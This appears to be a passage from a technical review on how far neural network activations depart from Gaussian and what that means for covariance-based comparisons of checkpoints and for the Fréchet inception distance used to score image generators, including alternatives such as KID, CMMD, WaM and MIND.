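Before the nonlinearity, the figures for the 16 trained vectors ranged from 29 to 79. The first block was unusual, since the median over all 12 blocks was only 0.51. Such figures don't show that any single unit has heavy tails, because units with very different means or scales could also produce them. For the residual stream, where the figures were near zero, Zhou and Bordelon measured only positions 255 and 1,023, so they would have missed any extreme values on the first token of a text, where such values are most common.

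*The geometry of BERT* (2025) also reports roughly Gaussian rows, based on a normality test of single vectors after a normalisation step. Like the other row measurements, this test does not show how any unit varies across inputs.

### A joint test on image encoders

In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) tested the joint distribution directly. They ran 5,000 photographs through six image encoders and whitened the final embeddings. They then compared the results with Gaussian clones, random samples with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings, processed in the same way. For this comparison, they calculated the whitening from one half of the data and applied it to the other half.

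The standard deviation of the whitened embeddings' distance from the centre was between 5.9 and 7.55 times that of their Gaussian clones. The distance also depended on direction. In CLIP ViT-L/14, an encoder trained on images and captions, points more closely aligned with the main axis of variation tended to lie nearer the centre (the correlation between alignment and distance was −0.45, compared with about zero for the Gaussian clone). All six encoders showed both effects, including DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

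This departure from Gaussian was barely visible in the individual units. The CLIP encoder's units had an average excess kurtosis of 0.02, compared with 0.54 along the principal axes. Each unit combines many principal axes, and by the central limit theorem such combinations tend to look Gaussian even when the activations as a whole are not.

Testing small samples also made the data look closer to Gaussian than they were. Betser and colleagues reported that about 98% of whitened image coordinates passed a normality test. Ahnouch and Elaachak got almost the same result, 98.7%, when they tested the images in groups of 250, as in the original study. When they tested all 5,000 images together, only 26.4% of coordinates passed, compared with 96.4% for a true Gaussian.

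A non-Gaussian cloud can pass such a test. Suppose a whitened layer has 768 dimensions, and its responses are Gaussian with variance 0.6 in every direction for half the inputs and 1.4 for the other half. The points then form two separate shells, about 21 and 33 from the centre. Each coordinate still has an excess kurtosis of only 0.48, and by Ahnouch and Elaachak's approximation the test would need about 940 inputs to detect it.

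However, *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026), a study of image classifiers that learn new classes over time, warns that joint tests such as Mardia's can reject normality in large, high-dimensional samples even when the deviation is too small to matter. The size of the deviation is therefore more useful than the test result.

The effect of CLIP's departure from Gaussian on the Wasserstein distance may be fairly small. The means and standard deviations of the whitened lengths are enough for a rough estimate. If every direction had the same variance, the difference in lengths between the CLIP embeddings and a matching Gaussian would add between 1.4% and 2.1% of the total variance to the squared distance. The two-shell example would add about 4%, and the Student t with three degrees of freedom adds 33% in 100 dimensions.

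This estimate leaves out differences in the directions of the points, such as clusters, and gives every direction equal weight. The leading directions of the embeddings Ahnouch and Elaachak studied accounted for 66% to 69% of the squared length before whitening and 9% to 27% afterward. Whitened lengths therefore mostly describe directions that had little variance before whitening, which contribute little to the real transport cost.

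None of the language-model studies described here includes a comparable joint test, so there is little direct evidence about how far hidden-layer activations in large language models are from jointly Gaussian.

### Why activations are not Gaussian

#### Nonlinearities and mixing

Rectifying nonlinearities are the simplest cause of non-Gaussian activations. ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, so a standard Gaussian input becomes a distribution with half its mass at zero and an excess kurtosis of about 2.4. GELU, a smoother version, has a similar effect, and raised the excess kurtosis from 0.03 to 3.09 in Zhou and Bordelon's untrained model.

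The next weight matrix usually undoes much of this. Suppose y is a weighted sum of independent values with variance 1 and excess kurtosis γ, and the squared weights w₁², w₂², … add up to 1. Then

excess kurtosis of y = γ (w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + …).

The sum of N independent, equally weighted values, each with excess kurtosis γ, has excess kurtosis γ/N. In the first block of the trained model, the MLP's final matrix combined 3,072 values with an excess kurtosis of 138 into outputs with an excess kurtosis close to zero.

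#### Residual addition

A residual connection adds a block's output to its input instead of replacing the input. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, argue that this preserves heavy tails. In a simplified model with independent units, they prove that dense mixing shrinks excess kurtosis in proportion to 1/N, but that adding back the original value prevents this reduction.

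Residual addition dilutes heavy tails, but much more slowly than mixing does in a wide layer. If a unit has excess kurtosis γ and a block adds independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, the sum has excess kurtosis γ/4. Residual addition also leaves an extreme value on the unit where it arose, so later blocks can add to it.

Ji and colleagues tested the idea on 24-layer language models. With residual connections and AdamW, a standard optimiser, excess kurtosis rose throughout training. KL Shampoo, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, slowed the rise but did not prevent it. In a model without residual connections that was trained with KL Shampoo, excess kurtosis stayed near zero, and was 0.259 in layer 16 after 50,000 steps.

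Zhou and Bordelon's results suggest that residual connections alone are not enough to cause heavy tails. They trained a model that had residual connections with Muon, another optimiser that works on whole matrices, and the entries of its residual stream stayed close to Gaussian. Their theory predicts that Muon keeps these entries Gaussian in very large networks, whereas Adam generally does not. The two experiments measured different positions and used different training recipes, so they do not show how much of the effect comes from the optimiser.

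#### Clusters

Activations also become non-Gaussian when different kinds of input produce different averages. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, grouped the inputs to Llama-3.2-3B by label, such as the topic of a news story, and examined each unit's responses within each group. The average excess kurtosis was between 0.16 and 0.99 on five datasets, and the average skewness was close to zero. Many units had different means for different labels, so their responses across all inputs form a mixture of roughly Gaussian distributions.

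Haider and colleagues also report that between 91% and almost 100% of units were practically normal within each group. But they counted a unit as normal if its cumulative distribution differed from a Gaussian's by at most 0.1. Uniform and Laplace distributions would both pass, with maximum differences of about 0.06, so the kurtosis figures are better evidence.

*GHOST* (2025) ran stricter tests on image classifiers, one for each combination of unit and class. The share of tests that rejected normality ranged from 0.56% for Swin-T to 8.27% for DenseNet-121. The paper describes the 2.79% rate for MAE-H as expected at 95% confidence, but its correction for multiple tests limits the chance of even one false rejection to 5%. With 1.28 million tests, 2.79% is about 36,000 rejections, far too many to be chance. The correction also means that each rejection requires very strong evidence, so many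 of the other cases may also be non-Gaussian.

The effect of a mixture on a unit's excess kurtosis depends on the sizes of its groups. If two equally common groups have variance 1 and means of −2 and 2, the unit's excess kurtosis is −1.28, which means lighter tails than a Gaussian's. But if 1% of inputs belong to a group whose mean is 5 higher than the rest, and each group still has variance 1, the excess kurtosis is about 3.7, so a rare topic can look like a heavy tail.

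#### Massive activations

The most extreme values in transformers are massive activations, entries of the residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical one. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), they appear in a handful of units at a single token position and hardly change from one text to another. That position is usually the first token, an "attention sink" that receives a large share of the model's attention but carries little content.

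McClendon and colleagues found that the units involved depend on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410m, a small language model, had no overlap between their three largest units. In the run they tracked most closely, the final top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

The size of the activations also changes during training. In experiments with different amounts of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at each step, the peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would cut the peak to about half. Two models could therefore have very different covariances just because they were trained with different amounts of weight decay.

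### One unit with the variance of 999

Consider a layer of 1,000 units. Unit 1 outputs 1,000 on one token in a thousand and 0 on all the others. Its mean is 1, so its variance is

0.001 × 1,000² − 1² = 999.

If the other 999 units are independent and each has variance 1, unit 1 has as much variance as all of them combined, even though it is inactive on 99.9% of tokens.

If unit 1's spike grows from 1,000 to 1,100 between two checkpoints, the squared Bures–Wasserstein distance between their feature covariances is 9.99. A 10% increase in the standard deviation of every ordinary unit would give the same result. We therefore can't tell from the distance alone whether training changed the whole layer or only one unit's value on one token in a thousand.

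A different problem with Gram matrices is that one shared spike can make almost unrelated networks look similar. Suppose two separately trained networks have nothing in common except that each has one such unit, which spikes on the same tokens. This could happen in practice, because the first token is the usual sink in many models. A rotation can align the two spikes, so the normalised Bures similarity (NBS) is 999/1,998, or 0.5. CKA squares the variances and gives 0.999, which would suggest that the networks are nearly identical.

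Rare spikes also make the estimates noisy. A random sample of 10,000 tokens contains about ten spikes, but the number varies. This variation adds about 50 to the expected squared distance between two independent samples from the same model, about as much as sampling error in the covariances of all the ordinary units. Including a fixed proportion of first tokens in every sample removes most of the noise from spikes.

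#### Excluding tokens and rescaling units

The table shows how three treatments change the example. The last column is the CKA between the two otherwise unrelated networks.

| Treatment | Variance of unit 1 | Share of total variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999 | 50% | 0.999 |
| Leave out the tokens with spikes | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Divide each unit by its standard deviation | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
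| Scale each token's vector to the same length | about 1 | 0.1% | about 0.001 |

Leaving out the sink tokens makes the result easiest to interpret, because the distance then describes ordinary tokens in their original units. Researchers must leave out the same tokens for both models. McClendon and colleagues found that the sink's position can vary between seeds, so it is safer to exclude any token that is a sink in either model. Researchers should also report how large the spikes were, because the spikes affect how the model distributes its attention.

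Dividing each unit by its standard deviation keeps every token. A comparison of two checkpoints should use the same reference checkpoint's standard deviations for both. If each checkpoint used its own, every unit would have variance 1 in both, and changes in variance would not affect the distance. With a shared reference, the 10% larger spike adds only 0.01 to the squared distance, while a 10% increase in all the ordinary units adds 9.99. However, a nearly constant unit now counts as much as any other.

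Scaling each token's vector is better justified in most transformers, because the next block normalises its input in much the same way. In the example, scaling each vector so that its average squared entry is 1 shrinks the spike from 1,000 to about 31.6, the largest value possible for one entry among 1,000, while ordinary tokens barely change. The distance therefore describes something close to what the next block receives, but it no longer shows whether some tokens have longer vectors than others.

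Subtracting the mean does little here, because unit 1's mean is only 1. It helps when some units have a large, nearly constant value on every token. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) studied this problem in language, vision, protein and genomic models in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured it by dividing the length of the mean vector by the length of the vector of standard deviations. This ratio was below 1 for GPT-2 but about 15 for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. At a ratio of 15, the mean accounts for 99.6% of the activations' average squared length, so a covariance computed without centring would contain little except the mean.

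The problem can be much worse in some layers of a model than in others. Simon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into interpretable features, and counted the "dead" features, those that never activated. In ESM3, a protein model, more than 80% were dead in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ratio predicted much of the variation in dead features at the start of training. Their formula assumes that activations have a Gaussian distribution around their mean. On some layers it predicted slightly too many dead features because the real activations had heavier tails than a Gaussian.

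Whitening, which they used for a few remaining problem layers, is unsuitable before a Bures–Wasserstein comparison. If we whiten each model with its own covariance, both covariances become the identity and the distance is always zero. Using a shared reference covariance avoids this, but it gives the directions with the least variance, which may contain little but noise, as much weight as those with the most.

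### Training towards a Gaussian

Some training methods deliberately make activations more Gaussian. In *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, Eftekhari and Papyan (2025) added a step to the normalisation layers of image classifiers. For each unit, the step stretches or compresses large values to bring the distribution closer to a bell shape, then adds Gaussian noise during training. A vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.5% to 75.3%, but this comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the Gaussian shape and how much from the noise. The method works on one unit at a time, and they checked joint normality only for pairs of units.

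Other researchers want to remove outliers so that a model can store its activations in fewer bits. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) measured them with a kurtosis score. The score is 1 when all units are equally large and approaches the number of units when one dominates. It compares the sizes of different units, so a high value does not mean that any one unit's responses have heavy tails.

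*Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) instead added a penalty on the kurtosis of each layer's outputs. Combined with training that simulates low precision, the penalty produced a 1-billion-parameter language model that used 4-bit weights and activations and was competitive with a 16-bit version.

Ji and colleagues change the architecture by removing residual connections. They also start with orthogonal weight matrices and use an optimiser that keeps them close to orthogonal. At full precision, their model averaged 43.5% accuracy on eight language tasks, compared with 45.2% for the best model with residual connections. With 8-bit weights and 6-bit activations, it averaged 41.4%, while neither residual model exceeded 38%. Training was slower, at 1.7 steps per second compared with 4.8 for the residual model with AdamW.

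Contrastive learning may produce roughly Gaussian representations without an explicit penalty. It trains a model to give similar representations to different versions of one image and different representations to other images. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) replaces the usual loss with one that is equivalent if the representations are Gaussian, and reports almost identical results. This supports using the Gaussian approximation in the loss, but it does not test whether the joint distribution is Gaussian. CLIP is also contrastive, but its embeddings failed Ahnouch and Elaachak's test.

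#### Aiming for the whole distribution

LeJEPA, a method for learning from unlabelled images, tries to make the whole cloud of representations a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Its penalty is SIGReg, which Zoabi and colleagues also tried. SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and tests whether each projection looks like a standard Gaussian. *LeJEPA* (2025) bases this test on the fact that a distribution must be Gaussian if all its one-dimensional projections are.

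Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the SIGReg penalty is weak at ordinary batch sizes. They confined batches of 256 points in 64 dimensions to a 48-dimensional subspace and adjusted the points to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted every batch as Gaussian. When the points occupied only 32 dimensions, it still accepted 90% of batches.

Using more random directions did not help. When a Gaussian cloud with the right total variance uses only r of N dimensions, its variance along a random direction differs from 1 by a random amount, whose own variance is

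2(N − r) / (r(N + 2)).

For N = 64 and r = 48, this is about 0.010. Sampling error in a batch of 256 contributes about 0.008, almost as much, so the missing dimensions are hard to detect. With 1,024 points, the sampling error falls to 0.002, and the test did reject the 48-dimensional batches.

Das and Chaudhari also argue that a Gaussian is the wrong target for this kind of training. LeJEPA uses a loss that pulls together the representations of different crops of one image. If all the crops have representations of the same length, this loss is proportional to that length squared times the disagreement between their directions. Training can therefore reduce the loss by giving ambiguous images shorter representations, which makes length depend on direction. In a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, length and direction are independent.

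On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 image classes, SIGReg gave an accuracy of 78.9%. A penalty that separately enforced the distribution of lengths a Gaussian would have, an even spread of directions, and independence between the two gave 80.0%. Dropping the independence requirement raised accuracy to 81.0%. The penalty on lengths is a one-dimensional squared 2-Wasserstein distance.

If a penalty of this kind succeeded, the Bures–Wasserstein formula would be accurate but much less useful for comparing models. Any two networks that reached the target would have the identity matrix as their feature covariance, so the distance between them would be zero, and researchers would have to compare their Gram matrices instead.

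## The same formula in judging image generators

Machine-learning researchers know the Bures–Wasserstein formula best as part of the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a score for image generators that Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. To compute it, researchers run real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and record 2,048 activations per image from its second-to-last layer. They then take the mean m and covariance Σ of each set:

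FID = ‖m_real − m_gen‖² + d²(Σ_real, Σ_gen).

FID is a squared distance, and lower is better. The usual test on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, compares 50,000 generated images with the training set. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the name to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet on distances between probability distributions. According to *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the Gaussian approximation was meant to save computation and reduce the number of images needed.

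FID compares two sets of images using one network, whereas a comparison of two checkpoints usually runs the same data through both. Both methods compare feature covariances in shared coordinates. In FID the coordinates are shared automatically because both sets of images pass through the same units. But no generated image corresponds to a particular real one, so FID can't be replaced by a comparison of Gram matrices, which requires paired inputs.

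### How far Inception features are from Gaussian

The recorded layer averages the outputs of rectified units over positions in the image, so none of its features can be negative. Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, plotted randomly chosen features from Inception-v3 and three ResNet-type classifiers and found a spike near zero in the histograms. They also tested every feature for normality on 50,000 ImageNet images, and all the features failed at the 1% level. With that many images, a feature would fail even if it deviated only slightly from normality. The histograms are better evidence because a spike at the edge of the possible range is a large deviation.

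In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) tested whether Inception's features for 30,000 photographs from the COCO dataset were jointly normal, and all three multivariate tests rejected normality. They had expected this, because Inception's final layer has to separate 1,000 classes with a linear classifier, which is easiest if the features form clusters.

The formula gives zero for any two distributions with equal means and covariances, even if one is clustered and the other is not. Jayasumana and colleagues compared a two-dimensional Gaussian with an equal mixture of four smaller ones, whose centres their supplementary material places at (±λ, 0) and (0, ±λ). If the original Gaussian has variance σ² in each direction, giving each small one a variance of σ² − λ²/2 keeps the overall covariance the same. As λ grows to √2σ, the four small Gaussians shrink to points, but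 the formula still gives zero. At that limit, with σ = 1, the true squared Wasserstein distance is about 0.81, compared with a total variance of 2.

Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, produced the same failure with images. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels to match the Inception mean and covariance of a set of real photographs. The adjusted images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a different set of real photographs from the same source. The comparison favors the noise, because Chen fitted the noise images to the same sample used to compute the scores, while the real photographs' 58.6 is entirely sampling error.

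A second test by Chen avoids this problem. Chen drew fresh samples from a two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as real Inception features. With 25,000 samples, FID was 2.00 for the two-cluster distribution and 1.99 for real features. More data would not separate the two scores, because both approach zero as the number of samples grows.

### Disagreement with human judgement

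Jayasumana and colleagues tested whether FID matches human judgment. They generated images with Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture in steps, and with a version that stopped refining early. Three raters compared the two images for each of 1,633 prompts.

| Measure | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won with raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
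| FID extrapolated to unlimited samples | 20.16 | 17.19 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for every measure except the raters' preference. KID and CMMD are both kernel distances, but KID uses features from Inception, and CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues propose, uses features from CLIP. Only CMMD agreed with the raters. In another test, Jayasumana and colleagues randomly replaced a fifth of the codes that a decoder uses to reconstruct each image. The images became visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02.

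These results suggest that the Gaussian assumption was not the main problem. Extrapolating FID removes most of its sampling bias, and KID doesn't assume a Gaussian, yet both still gave the worse model the better score. Both use Inception features, as FID does. CMMD changes both the features and the distance, and the comparison with raters did not include a Fréchet distance on CLIP features, so we can't tell from it how much each change contributed. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, so it proves that FID can be badly wrong but not how often.

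How well FID tracks sample quality also depends on the reference images. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) examined six datasets and found that FID tracked improvements in quality better when the reference features were tightly concentrated, as they are for collections of faces. With more varied datasets, FID scores could get worse as the samples got better. The same pattern appeared with other feature networks and distances, so replacing Inception may not fully solve the problem.

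### Training a generator to lower its FID

The best image generators now get better FID scores than real photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50,000 real validation images from ImageNet score 1.68 against the training set, while its best generators reach 0.72 (lower is better). Human raters still preferred the real photographs to the images from every generator tested.

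Yang and colleagues reached such low scores by training directly on the distance. Estimating the covariance takes tens of thousands of images, far more than fit in a training batch, so they kept running averages of the generated features' mean and second moments and calculated gradients only through the current batch of 1,024 images.

Training a generator with this method on Inception features gave an FID of 0.81, and training on features from SigLIP 2, a newer image-and-text model, gave 7.71. But in the feature space of CLIP, which played no part in the training, the SigLIP 2 generator's images were about half as far from the training images as the Inception generator's.

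Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this problem "Fréchet hacking". When they continued training a generator on Inception features from step 50,000 to step 75,000, its Fréchet distance fell by 29% in Inception's feature space but rose by 8.5% in CLIP's. They also learned a single noise pattern that lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 when added to every image, even though it visibly spoiled the pictures. Berthet and colleagues made changes too small to see to 4,096 copies of one image and cut FID to 11% of its original value.

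### Kernels, mixtures and slices

Several alternatives use more than the mean and covariance.

| Measure | Zero when | Choices besides the feature network | Main cost for n images and d features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | means and covariances match | none | about d³ operations, plus tens of thousands of images |
| KID | moments up to the third match | degree of the polynomial | about n²d operations |
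| CMMD | the distributions match | width of the kernel | about n²d operations |
| WaM | the fitted mixtures match | number of Gaussians, K | fitting K covariances, then K² Bures–Wasserstein distances |
| MIND | the distributions match, given enough directions | number of directions | one projection and one sort per direction |

KID and CMMD are both versions of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel k(x, y) scores how similar two feature vectors are, and

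MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are different real images and y and y′ are different generated ones. Leaving out the pairing of each image with itself makes the estimate unbiased. KID uses a polynomial kernel of degree three. CMMD uses exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) with σ = 10 and multiplies the result by 1,000.

The CMMD kernel can in principle detect any difference between distributions. But if σ is much larger than the typical distance between feature vectors, expanding the exponential shows that MMD² is close to ‖m_x − m_y‖²/σ², which compares only the means. Jayasumana and colleagues report that the choice of σ did not change the overall trends. In their test on 30,000 images, MMD took 0.07 seconds to compute and the Fréchet distance took 7 seconds. Needing fewer images probably matters more than the faster computation, since FID needed over 20,000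 for a reliable value and CMMD was stable with far fewer.

Luzi and colleagues keep the Bures–Wasserstein formula but fit several Gaussians to each set of features. Their measure, WaM, calculates the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between every Gaussian in one mixture and every Gaussian in the other. It then moves weight from one mixture to the other in the way that minimizes the average of these squared distances, weighted by the amount moved. This considers only some of the possible couplings, so the result is at least as large as the true squared distance between the mixtures. The single-Gaussian formula never exceeds the true value, which therefore lies between the two.

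The drawback is the number of parameters. Luzi and colleagues chose 15 Gaussians for Inception, and each has a covariance with about 2.1 million separate entries. With 50,000 images, each Gaussian gets an average of only 3,300, so sampling error is probably a bigger problem than it is for FID. Fitting and comparing mixtures of 20 Gaussians took about 160 seconds, while FID took roughly 20 seconds.

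MIND, the measure Berthet and colleagues propose, is a sliced Wasserstein distance. It projects both sets of features onto random directions, sorts the projected values, and averages the squared differences between values of equal rank. A constant factor brings the scores close to FID's usual range. MIND reliably separated real from generated pictures with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000.

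Much of this gain seems to come from projecting the features, not from using information beyond the covariance. Berthet and colleagues also tested a sliced FID, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of each projection, and it ranked five training checkpoints about as well as MIND. This is plausible because random projections tend to look Gaussian. However, MIND was harder to manipulate. The invisible changes that cut FID to 11% of its original value cut MIND to 31%, sliced FID to 4% and MMD to 12%.

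### The case for keeping FID

Despite these problems, FID remains widely used. *M3-Score* (2026) describes it as still the most frequently reported metric in medical image synthesis. One good reason to use it is that researchers can compare new results with earlier ones. Another is convenience, since they need to store only the mean and covariance of a reference dataset.

FID also detects some common faults well. In one of Chen's experiments, each sample contained 200 CIFAR-10 images, with their features reduced to 128 dimensions. When two of the ten classes were missing, a test using FID detected the loss in 93% of trials, compared with 88% for KID, 83% for MIND and 85% for ZID, Chen's own measure, which combines six statistics. When all features were moved 5% closer to their mean, FID detected the change in only 8% of trials and ZID in 97%. On a face generator, FID rose from 7.0 to 22.1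 to 57.9 as Chen further restricted the variety of the output, and KID ranked the settings in the same order.

The training results are evidence for the distance as well as against it. Yang and colleagues took a generator that normally needs 50 refinement steps and trained it to work in one step, using only Fréchet distances in three feature spaces. Raters preferred their trained models to the originals. Means and covariances must therefore contain a good deal of information about image quality, at least when they come from more than one network.

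Wu describes FID as a Gaussian proxy that takes little compute and is most trustworthy when researchers control the feature network, preprocessing, sample size and task. Preprocessing is easy to overlook, but different resizing methods or JPEG settings can change the score, and sometimes improve it when the images get worse. FID still seems a reasonable choice for comparing versions of one generator under fixed conditions, but small differences between scores from separate papers deserve much less trust.

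### Lessons for comparing networks

The equal-moment problem affects comparisons of checkpoints' feature covariances, but it does not apply in the same way to Gram matrices. Doubts about using Inception to judge pictures do not apply to a comparison of two networks, which uses their own activations and is not meant to measure human taste. Manipulation is a concern mainly when the distance is part of the training objective, as it is in AEGIS.

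Raw Fréchet distances can differ by orders of magnitude between feature spaces, so Yang and colleagues divide each one by the distance between real validation and training images in the same space. A researcher comparing drift in several layers of a network could similarly divide each layer's distance by a baseline for that layer.

Another of Chen's results shows how sampling error can hide a loss of variety. With 2,500 real images in each sample, FID was 19.50. After Chen moved every feature vector in one sample 10% closer to the mean, it fell slightly, to 19.43. If T is the total variance, E is the sampling excess and c is the shrinkage factor, the covariance part of the expected score is

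T(1 − c)² + cE.

Shrinking the activations slightly reduces the second term more than it increases the first. A checkpoint with slightly shrunken activations can therefore appear closer to the original than the original itself does on new inputs.

A single distance also can't show what kind of change has occurred. *Geometric Decomposition of Generative Feature Shift* addresses this by splitting the squared distance into two parts. Let A be the reference covariance, with distinct eigenvalues a₁, a₂, …, and write the optimal map T from A to B in the axes of A's ellipsoid. Then

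d²(A, B) = the sum of aᵢ(Tᵢᵢ − 1)² + the sum of aᵢTᵢⱼ² over i ≠ j.

The first sum, which the paper calls spectral, measures stretching along the reference axes. The second, which it calls organisational, measures mixing between them. The split does not assume Gaussian features, but it needs invertible matrices, so the paper adds a small multiple of the identity to each.

In a test with eight clusters of points, three changes gave similar squared distances, between 0.074 and 0.080. The spectral share was 99% when the clusters' relative sizes changed, 7% when clusters merged and 4% when a new one appeared. The name "spectral" can mislead, because the share can be large even when the eigenvalues stay the same. For example, rotating the ellipse diag(4, 1) by 90 degrees gives a spectral share of 100%, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives 42%.

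The paper also tested whether the split helps distinguish images of a new class from fresh images of a familiar one. Adding it to a set of existing measures reduced the prediction error by 16.6% when the proportion of replaced images was fixed, but the improvement was small when the overall distance was the same for both kinds of change.
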